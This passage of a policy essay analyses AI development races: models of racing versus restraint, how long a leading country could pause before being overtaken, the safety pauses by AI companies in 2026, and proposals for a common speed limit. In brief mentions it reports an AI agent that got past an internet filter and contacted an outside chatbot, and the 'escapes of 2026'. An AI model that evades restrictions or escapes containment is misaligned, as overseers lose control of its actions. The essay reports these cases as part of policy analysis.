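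The companies may still race. When the danger is low, racing can last but mutual restraint can't. When the danger is moderate, either can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. Racing breaks down only when the danger is high. When the companies restrain themselves, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. If the rival catches up first, both pause, provided they haven't gone too far beyond safety knowledge. In this case, the leader can be careful without staying ahead because its rival has the same reason to stop.

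That restraint depends on each company knowing what the other has built. Fudenberg and Koh find that it is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden until release, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Anthropic, for example, recently used Claude Mythos Preview internally before announcing it. Both of the economists' models are about companies, but they think the models might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

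### Racing companies and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a race between companies in one country with a common rule for all of them. Three equally advanced laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to use for capability research. Faster research gets the laboratory to the end of the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate.

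Gan expresses the pressure to hurry as a hurdle, the reduction in total danger a laboratory requires before it will accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule, the only cost of delay is that profits arrive later, so he puts the hurdle at 0.25% a month. Laboratories that decide separately count only a third of the danger their own research adds, which triples the hurdle to 0.75%. Competition for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever finishes early adds another 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3%.

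| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They decide separately, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If one laboratory alone cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three laboratories. However, Gan assumes the laboratories start level, so his result doesn't show what would happen if a company with a clear lead slowed down.

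The inputs are assumptions about a scenario, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the prize so that racing laboratories would choose to spend half their compute on research. Because he assumed that racing takes 18 months, his model isn't evidence for that figure, but it does calculate how much longer the takeoff would last under a common rule. If the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no prize, however strong, would produce the race he assumes. If the danger of racing were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would lower it to about 4%, so the rule would still help, but there would be less risk to remove.

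The 69-month estimate also depends on the assumption that compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. Compute would grow almost 3,000-fold in that time, so a laboratory could finish while spending almost nothing on research. A rule that strict would probably discourage investors from paying for so many chips. The direction of the result seems more reliable than the number of months.

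Requiring more safety work doesn't remove the reason to hurry. When Gan raises the share of compute every laboratory uses for safety from 5% to 25%, racing laboratories also raise the share they use for research from 50% to 75%. The chance of disaster falls to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same share for safety. He concludes that the White House Accord, which provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, could lower the risk without slowing the race.

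Adding competitors makes the race faster. In Gan's calculations, a race between two laboratories lasts about 28 months and carries a 53% chance of disaster, while a race among four lasts under 15 months and carries an 81% chance. Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that dividing an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

Openness could also end the race between companies in this model. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. But foreign rivals could read the discoveries too, as Gan points out, so a country that used openness to slow its own companies would give up part of its lead over other countries. A common rule on speed wouldn't require companies to publish their discoveries.

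### An experiment with paid volunteers

Evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. They paired participants and told each to act as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

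In each round, players each earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose everything. The chance of this rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

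The payoffs imply these average earnings for two players who tie after nine rounds, the expected length of the game:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | How often participants chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Participants in the 90% group still chose Unsafe more than half the time, although two players who always did so would lose most of what they could have earned. This fits the idea that people race even when it hurts them. It doesn't show that competition was the cause, because no group played without a rival.

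The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title implies. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that participants' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found the effect of falling behind, so it is more likely to be a coincidence than if they had predicted it.

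After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into about 57%. The result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In simpler versions that didn't separate rounds by what the players had just chosen, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often than those who were behind.

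The opponent's last move was a much more reliable predictor. In the simpler versions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after an opponent chose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that even this is only an association, since each choice depends on everything that has already happened in the game.

The experiment is weak evidence of how states would behave. The participants played for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, while a government has advisers, voters and years to decide. More importantly, an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. In an AI race, one country's carelessness could harm everyone, and the other models depend on that shared danger.

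### How large would the lead have to be?

Armstrong and his colleagues' formula gives a rough answer in months:

lead needed = enmity × months of progress that full safety work would cost

| Cost of full safety work | Lead needed, enmity 0.4 | Lead needed, enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 4.8 months |
| 12 months | 4.8 months | 9.6 months |
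| 24 months | 9.6 months | 19.2 months |

If the follower believes in the danger, a careful leader can stay ahead with a lead shorter than the delay its caution causes. The follower would have to neglect safety to overtake, and it would rather lose than accept such a high risk of disaster. A follower that thinks the risk is imaginary will overtake whenever it can, so the leader needs a lead as long as the whole delay. Persuading rivals that the danger is real could therefore shorten the lead it needs by months.

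With enmity at 0.8, a lead of six and a half months over China would allow about eight months of safety work. But the top American company has typically had only six or seven weeks before another company overtook it. Even with enmity at 0.4, a six-week lead would allow less than four months of safety work. A company's lead over its closest rival limits how much safety work it can do, and an American company's closest rival is usually another American company. A shared rule for all American companies would let them use the longer lead over China.

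In Gan's scenario, if the United States led by twelve months and its companies followed a common rule that used the whole lead for delay, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 47%. These figures exclude any danger from Chinese models. Getting the chance down to 6% would take 51 months of delay, more than twice the longest lead Anthropic proposes. If safety research were more productive than Gan assumes, the same delay would reduce the risk more.

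These estimates assume the follower moves at the leader's old pace, which may not be true once the leader slows down. They also depend on how decisive the race is, since a short lead is less dangerous in a less decisive race, and on whether the loser's systems can also cause a disaster, which would limit what even a long lead can achieve.

The leader's motives matter most. A company or country that fears disaster enough may pause even without a lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's second model, provided its rival shares the fear and each can see what the other is doing. One that wants profit or power more than safety could hurry even if it were years ahead.

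## How long could a leader slow down before being overtaken?

A country with a six-month lead could probably stop developing frontier models for six months to a little over a year before its rival caught up. If it slowed down instead of stopping, it could stay ahead for much longer. The range is wide because a follower that depends on copying the leader slows down when the leader stops, and nobody knows how much of a follower's progress comes from copying. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, mostly for a few weeks at a time. Those pauses were short compared with the American lead over China but long compared with either company's lead over the other.

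### What happens to the follower when the leader stops

The economist behind the previous section's model of three racing laboratories has also modelled a race between two countries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower that advances in two ways. Its own research adds an amount a each month. It also copies the leader, which closes a fixed fraction δ of the capability gap G each month, so a wide gap gives it more to copy:

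follower's monthly progress = a + δG

Suppose the leader has been gaining 1 point a month and the follower, 6 points behind, has been keeping pace. The calendar lag is six months. If the follower gets 0.2 points a month from its own research and 0.8 from copying, it copies about 13% of the gap each month. After the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy:

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from copying |
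|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The follower catches up after twelve months, twice the six-month calendar lag, because it slows down as it closes the 6-point gap. The leader had covered those 6 points at a steady 1 point a month.

To get the general formula, note that the gap shrinks by a + δG each month, which is δ times the quantity G + a/δ. That quantity therefore falls by the same percentage every month, like the radioactivity of a decaying material. When the follower draws level, G is zero and only a/δ remains, so the quantity has fallen by a factor of 1 + u, where u = δG/a is the ratio of copying to own research on the day the leader stopped. The time this takes is

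T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

In the example, u is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and δ is 0.133, so T* is ln(5) / 0.133, or about 12 months. Dividing T* by the calendar lag gives

catch-up time / calendar lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio is 1 for a follower that does everything itself, and it rises as copying becomes more important. The table shows catch-up times in months for different lags.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 8-month lag |
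|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 58% | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 80% | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 94% | 12 | 18 | 24 |

### Is twelve months a realistic figure?

The AI Futures Project proposed that a follower four to eight months behind would need about twelve months to catch up. Gan took these figures as given and worked backwards to find how much copying they imply, which is 94% for a four-month lag, 80% for six months and 58% for eight. Nobody has measured the share directly. Gan's paper is a single-author preprint. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, and he presents the numbers as a scenario.

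ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* accepts the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation roughly halves China's lag, and concludes that without American advances to follow, China would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. Chinese developers also save money by waiting, because training data and practice environments that American laboratories buy at a premium become much cheaper a few months later.

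These figures imply that Chinese developers would need about seven months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, if they kept the full benefit of what they had already copied. They would need 13 or 14 months if that benefit faded completely because there was nothing new to copy. Gan's figure of twelve months is near the top of this range.

The two accounts differ over how well China would do alone. ChinaTalk estimates that China would keep pace at a greater distance, while according to Gan, the follower would fall further behind every month. Compute makes a large difference. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in only 4.4 months. This is less than the six-month lag because the follower would have more compute than the leader had at the same level.

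A leader can make the follower take longer to catch up by reducing either the follower's copying or the follower's own research. In the example above, halving either one on the day the leader stops would extend the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16, and ending copying altogether would extend it to 30. Reducing copying requires measures such as better security and limits on distillation, while chip controls mainly reduce the follower's own research.

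### How slowly can a leader move and stay ahead?

A leader that keeps moving has much more room. The follower's copying fades to nothing as it draws level, so it can overtake only if its own research is faster than the leader's total progress. A leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research therefore never loses its place. The gap settles at

(leader's speed − a) / δ

Although the leader stays in front, its safety margin shrinks. With the same numbers as before:

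| Leader's speed (points a month) | What happens to the gap | Catch-up time if the leader later stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays at 6 points | 12 months |
| 0.5 | Shrinks towards 2.25 points | 7 months |
| 0.3 | Shrinks towards 0.75 points | 3 months |
| 0.2 | Shrinks towards zero | Almost none |
| 0.1 | The follower overtakes after about 16 months | None |

A leader that halves its speed for a few years can stay ahead throughout, but it can't then stop for a year in an emergency without being overtaken.

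In Gan's full model, where progress speeds up as AI improves, the leader can slow down even further without being overtaken. The follower's own research runs at 13% of the pace the leader could reach at the same level of capability. Because research speed rises only with the square root of compute, the leader can match the follower's pace with very little compute. At full speed, the leader uses 50% of its compute for capability research, but it needs only 50% × 0.13², or about 0.9%, to stay ahead. In one of Gan's examples, a leader that uses only 0.5% is overtaken after about 20 months.

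This threshold relies on the assumption that the follower can do little research on its own. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese laboratory's research would then proceed at about 53% of the American one's pace, four times Gan's figure. The American laboratory would need about 29% of its usual research compute to keep up, compared with less than 2% in Gan's scenario. By the formula above, that much independent research would also cut the catch-up time for a six-month lag to about eight months.

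A leader that lost first place might regain it. In Gan's scenario, a leader that stopped for 36 months would be overtaken after 12, but it would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 40. It could catch up because the follower, once in front, would have nobody to copy. This would reassure only a leader that cared mainly about who builds such AI first, since the follower could still do a lot of damage during its two years as the most capable country.

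### Safety rules that slow the leader at the wrong time

The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its length. In Gan's model, a leader at full speed takes 15 months to get halfway through the takeoff and three more to finish it. Gan assigns three-quarters of the danger to those last three months. He also assumes the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader.

Gan tests several domestic rules on the assumption that the follower keeps racing. One caps the risk a developer may create in any month, and another makes developers wait before using their newest model for research. Both reduce the chance that the leader's AI causes a disaster but increase the overall chance of one. They slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff, which lets a less careful follower catch up when both countries' systems are extremely capable. A rule that reserves a minimum share of compute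 for work other than research spreads the delay over the whole period.

A complete stop at the beginning does much better. If the leader alone pauses for twelve months and continues its safety research, the chance of a disaster anywhere falls from 80% to 29%. This result relies on the very strong assumption that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. For a 24-month pause by both countries, Gan calculates that dropping this assumption raises the risk from 7% to 79%.

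In November 2026, Dario Amodei asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. He wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. This wait resembles the second rule in Gan's test, so it could backfire if China kept racing and had nearly caught up. That risk is a reason to introduce the wait early and combine it with limits on copying, though the evidence for the risk comes from one model with invented inputs.

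### The pauses of 2026

Leading developers did slow some of their work in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong.

| Company | Period | What it held back | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February to June | General release of Mythos | About four months | The model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI | August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | Safety work after the attack on Hugging Face |
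| Anthropic | August | Riskier training environments | Several weeks | Better alignment and security |
| OpenAI | From September | Most work on its most capable models that involved software tools | No end date announced | Agents getting around restrictions |
| Anthropic | November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better alignment and security |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the August pause, when the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The September pause came after an agent got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Anthropic announced its own August measures in *Improving our alignment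 and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic's latest delay is the only one that affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. The company says no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times) reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. More than 100 further employees are moving to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Smaller research projects continued, which will recover part of the lost time (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*).

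Outsiders can't confirm how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only the company knew the original date and that it alone decides when its safety work is good enough. But the article also says there probably was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Funds that track a major share index also had to buy the stock that day, which may explain part of the rise.

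Anthropic's November delay went further than its policy seems to require. Since February, the policy has required a pause only if the company has a significant lead over its competitors. American companies usually hold first place for about seven weeks, so Anthropic could nearly always argue that its lead is too small. The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes wait anyway, at a time it chooses, but it is much weaker evidence of what the company would do if its safeguards were failing and a rival were about to overtake it.

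### Did rivals gain from the pauses?

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is the clearest case of a developer losing ground by waiting. Anthropic staff had the model in February, and by April OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown a similar jump in hacking ability. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI must have been developing GPT-5.5 before it could respond to Anthropic's decision, so the delay helped OpenAI narrow the gap but didn't cause its progress.

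OpenAI's August pause did little visible harm to its position. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it lifted the hold on its largest run. The September pause did more harm, because OpenAI cancelled a planned release. Parrack estimates that failed runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months in total. He argues that a steadier pace might lose no time overall if it prevented such failures, but that would hold only if the slower work was also more careful.

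Anthropic's rivals released several strong models in the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei, lists four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. These releases can't show the effect of delaying pretraining, because moving the start of training from November to January won't affect release dates until 2027. Google and Moonshot must also have started work on their autumn models well before Anthropic announced its delay.

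Meanwhile, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's delay may be useful for security, but even if the company had stopped all work for six weeks and kept to the doubled pace for the rest of the year, it would still have made nearly 1.8 times the previous year's progress.

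### What Amodei says about the lead over China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that slowing down to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent the time on alignment. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

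He says a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, and he wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He also accepts that the size of the US lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

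Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If China did all its own research, that lead would let American companies stop completely for six to twelve months before China caught up. A stop could last Amodei's extra year or two only if about 80% of China's progress came from copying, and even then it would use up the entire lead. Slowing down instead of stopping would make the lead last longer, as would the controls he asks for. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei never establishes which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much or for how long. Without those answers, nobody can say how much of the lead is available for safety work.

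Amodei's follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for capability research. For now, Anthropic will wait only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that reaching the most dangerous level might take six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks at most, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could continue the research during each wait.

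ChinaTalk suggests gaining time by holding finished models back for longer before public release. Chinese developers couldn't distil a model they had no access to, so an extra six months of testing might delay them by nearly as much. American developers would have time to find faults in each model without slowing the development of the next. Holding models back would do nothing about dangers that arise inside the laboratory, such as the escapes of 2026.

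### Why one company can't use the national lead

If the leading American company stops, another overtakes it within weeks. The United States keeps its lead over China but becomes no more careful. Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Compute is divided in the same way. Parrack puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one, but each American laboratory has only the 3.5-to-one advantage over its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this smaller advantage makes research 1.9 times as fast, which fits the square-root rule Gan uses. By the same rule, a project that combined all American compute would do research three times as fast as one that combined all of China's. If China pooled its compute and the United States didn't, each American laboratory would have a much smaller advantage. Parrack lists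 this possibility among the objections to his argument.

### A common rule for every American company

With a common rule, no company would fall behind domestic rivals by slowing down. Companies would struggle to write such a rule themselves, since an agreement between competitors to delay their products could break antitrust law. Amodei therefore wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, and suggests checkpoints where a model must meet certain safety standards before its developer can advance or release it, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. OpenAI's leaders responded to his November essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

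The rule's design would affect who benefits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race when he asked everyone to slow down. A rule from Congress would answer part of that objection, though large companies would still lobby over its details. The Institute for Progress would have the government define in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. A company that crossed one of those limits would have an incentive to move staff and compute into safety research or putting existing models to use. The institute also wants any policy to avoid disadvantaging careful companies and countries.

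A shared rule would leave the companies separate, so they could still compete on price, products and safety. But it would need inspectors who can tell permitted from forbidden research inside several secretive companies. It would also need political support it doesn't yet have. In September, President Trump dismissed the calls for a slower pace, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

### A single national project

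The United States could also merge its frontier developers into one project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, the research group that published Parrack's article, examined this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would end the race between Western developers, so no domestic rival could overtake the project. Pooling their chips and researchers could also lengthen the lead over China, and the government could concentrate its security staff on one organisation.

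Hadshar and Davidson doubt that all these benefits would appear. China might treat a national project as a threat, speed up its own work and try harder to steal from the project. The project would not necessarily be easier to secure, because it could have as many staff and data centres as the companies it replaced. They worry most about power, because a single project would have no domestic rival with comparable AI, and whoever controlled it could become very hard to remove. For this reason, they tentatively conclude that a merger would do more harm than good.

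A national project would also have to choose to slow down, which the Manhattan Project didn't do after Germany was no longer a competitor. Its directors and the president could use the longer lead however they wished, whereas a common rule at least sets the limit in law. Merging rival companies would also take time, possibly more than the few months the merger was meant to save.

Companies could merge voluntarily on a smaller scale. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. Two companies that did this could combine their leads, but OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival qualifies, and the commitment doesn't bind any other company.

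### How much time different plans would give

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, sorts safety plans by the political will and time available for them. It distinguishes a company's lead from a country's.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rival governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years |
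| B | The US government, which makes a longer American lead a top priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, without much government help | One to nine months, probably near the lower end |
| D | A small group of employees at a company that won't use its lead | Almost none |

Anthropic's six-week delay is near the lower end of Plan C, and OpenAI's two-week pause is closer to Plan D. A lead of six or seven months over China would fit Plan C if one company held all of it, but no American company does. The common rule Amodei proposes could let all American developers use that lead. Reaching even the lower end of Plan B would also require that the government lengthen the lead or that Chinese developers depend on copying as heavily as Gan assumes.

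## How would a lead change the order in which things arrive?

A lead makes the world safer if safety knowledge or defences arrive before the dangers they address. In 2026, American developers gave chosen defenders early access to AI that was unusually good at hacking, months before any freely downloadable model was likely to match it. The case for a lead is weaker when the danger is losing control of AI, because competing for a lead can bring that danger closer, and a careful country that finishes first may still face a careless rival that catches up.

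### Differential technological development

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, coined the term "differential technological development" for this way of thinking. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He thought governments probably couldn't stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needed no rare materials or large factories. But he thought they could influence how fast each technology arrived, and perhaps which came first.

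Suppose a new weapon will arrive in five years and the defence against it in eight. Delaying both by a year still leaves three years without protection. Bringing only the defence forward by two years cuts the gap to one year.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the principle into advice for governments and research funders. Their model is climate policy, which promotes low-emission technologies to replace more harmful ones. They would delay technologies that increase a risk and advance three kinds that reduce it. Defensive technologies protect people from a danger, as a vaccine does. Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less harmful, and substitutes do its job with less risk. This works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. The researchers think both are sometimes possible.

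Bostrom's example was superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. He feared that someone would release tiny self-copying machines that destroyed the natural world. He wanted superintelligence to come first because it could help people defend against such machines, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

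Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 10%, and that a superintelligence that goes well removes the danger from nanotechnology. The total risk is then 20% if superintelligence comes first, but 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) if nanotechnology comes first, because the world has to survive both.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. If developing superintelligence first raised the risk from nanotechnology from 10% to 30%, the total risk would be 44%. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans. A ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop the most determined actors, and ASML's monopoly on the best chip-making machines suggests that some technologies can stay in few hands for a decade or more.

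Bostrom's 2002 paper also contains an early argument for a lead by careful countries. He considered an advance neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally. But he thought such an advance was good if "countries we identify as responsible" made it, because it would increase their superiority over potential enemies. Most progress in general-purpose AI helps attack and defence alike, since the same model can find a flaw for someone who wants to repair it or someone who wants to exploit it.

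### Does racing leave less time for safety research?

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing would make researchers reach each new level of AI capability knowing less than they would have at a slower pace. In their example, racing doubles the speed of development, so a better system replaces each one in half the time. Researchers then have half as long to study and use AI at any given level of capability.

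The usual reply is that safety research depends on better AI. Researchers learn more from a system that resembles the dangerous ones they worry about, and capable AI can do some of the research. Slowing development would then slow safety research too.

Suppose AI passes through three levels of capability, and a month of safety research produces more at each higher level. A steady developer spends six months at each level, and a racing developer spends three.

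| Level | Safety knowledge gained each month | Steady developer's total by the end of the level | Racing developer's total by the end of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 42 | 21 |

After nine months, the racing developer has 21 units of safety knowledge and the steady one has 12, so better AI has sped up safety research. But the racing developer is about to move beyond level 3 with those 21 units, while the steady developer will have 42 when it does so. If the danger depends on how capable the AI is, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that racing makes it worse, even when AI helps with safety research. The date matters more for dangers that continue whatever AI developers do, such as a natural pandemic that AI might help prevent.

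The racing developer could combine speed and caution by stopping at the end of level 3 and doing safety research for another five and a quarter months. It would then have the same 42 units as the steady developer, after a little over 14 months instead of 18. This is the strongest case for gaining a lead and then using it for safety research. The plan works only if the developer actually stops, its nearest rival is more than five months behind, and level 3 is safe enough to work with.

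Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a racing developer would stop. They use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's most capable AI stays within the range of capabilities the developer knows how to handle. Tests can indicate that the next system will fall outside that range, but this warning is of little use if competitive pressure keeps the developer from acting on it. Much safety research consists of such tests. Competition also tempts developers to use their AI to improve capabilities instead of safety, which would make the racing developer's totals even lower than in the table.

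They add that society has to prepare too. Faster AI progress doesn't speed up lawmaking to the same degree, and better machine learning won't by itself produce a political agreement between China and the United States. A lead that gave laboratories enough time for technical work could still leave society too little time to prepare.

### What waiting does to the danger

Gan gives the relationship between safety knowledge and danger a mathematical form. In words, his formula is

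monthly danger = (danger from existing AI + danger per step × speed of progress) / e^S

where S is the amount of safety knowledge. Existing AI can cause harm for as long as it is in use. The danger per step comes from training a more capable system whose behaviour nobody yet understands. A pause removes the second danger immediately but not the first, which shrinks only as safety research continues.

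In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual pace adds 1.03 to S. This reduces the danger at every later level of capability to e^−1.03, or about 36%, of what it would have been, and two years reduce it to about 13%. Extra computing power is a weak substitute for time, because a developer that quadruples the share of its compute used for safety learns only 1.5 times as fast.

The calculation favours a pause at the beginning because Gan assumes safety research is equally productive whatever AI is available. If better AI makes safety research more productive, as in the table above, some of the pause should come later, when each month of research achieves more. But AI is then more dangerous to keep using, and a leader may have little warning before it becomes too dangerous.

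### Can trying to lead cost more time than it gains?

Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, follows an argument about funding nanotechnology through several reversals. Nanotechnology would be useful, so responsible people should fund it. It would also be dangerous, so perhaps they shouldn't. But irresponsible people would then develop it, so the responsible ones should fund it after all. The next step, and the most relevant to AI, is that if the responsible side is already ahead, extra money only brings the technology sooner and leaves less time to prepare.

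An early start on a large AI research effort could instead give society more time between taking the danger seriously and facing it. The argument, as Betz (2017) sets it out in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, is that people will prepare seriously only once such an effort is under way, and that an effort takes longer the earlier it starts, because the tools available at the start are worse.

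This is a weaker argument for speeding up AI research now than it was for starting it early. The large projects already exist, so more money mostly shortens the time to prepare, which the argument was meant to lengthen.

A lead can shorten the time the world has to prepare, depending on how a country gains it. Suppose the leader is 60 months from a dangerous capability and the follower is 66. If the leader stops just short of it and waits, the world has 66 months to prepare and can study nearly dangerous AI for the last six. Now suppose the leader invests heavily and gets there in 48 months, while the follower copies some of its advances and needs 58. The lead has grown from six months to ten, but the world has eight fewer months to prepare.

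| How the leader gains its lead | Months before the leader stops | Months it can wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| It speeds itself up | 48 | 10 | 58 |
| It slows the follower down | 60 | 10 | 70 |

If the leader speeds up, it loses 12 ordinary months and gains four in which researchers can study much better AI. This is worthwhile only if each of those four is worth more than three ordinary months and the leader actually waits. Slowing the follower down also gains four months, without losing any, provided the follower doesn't respond by working harder. On this reasoning, better security and limits on copying are safer ways to gain a lead than a larger training budget.

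In Gan's scenario, most of the benefit of slowing the follower comes from the leader using the extra time to pause for longer. Halving the rate at which the follower copies lowers the chance of disaster from 29% to 25% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months. If the leader also extends its pause to about 15 months, the chance falls to 18%. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes.

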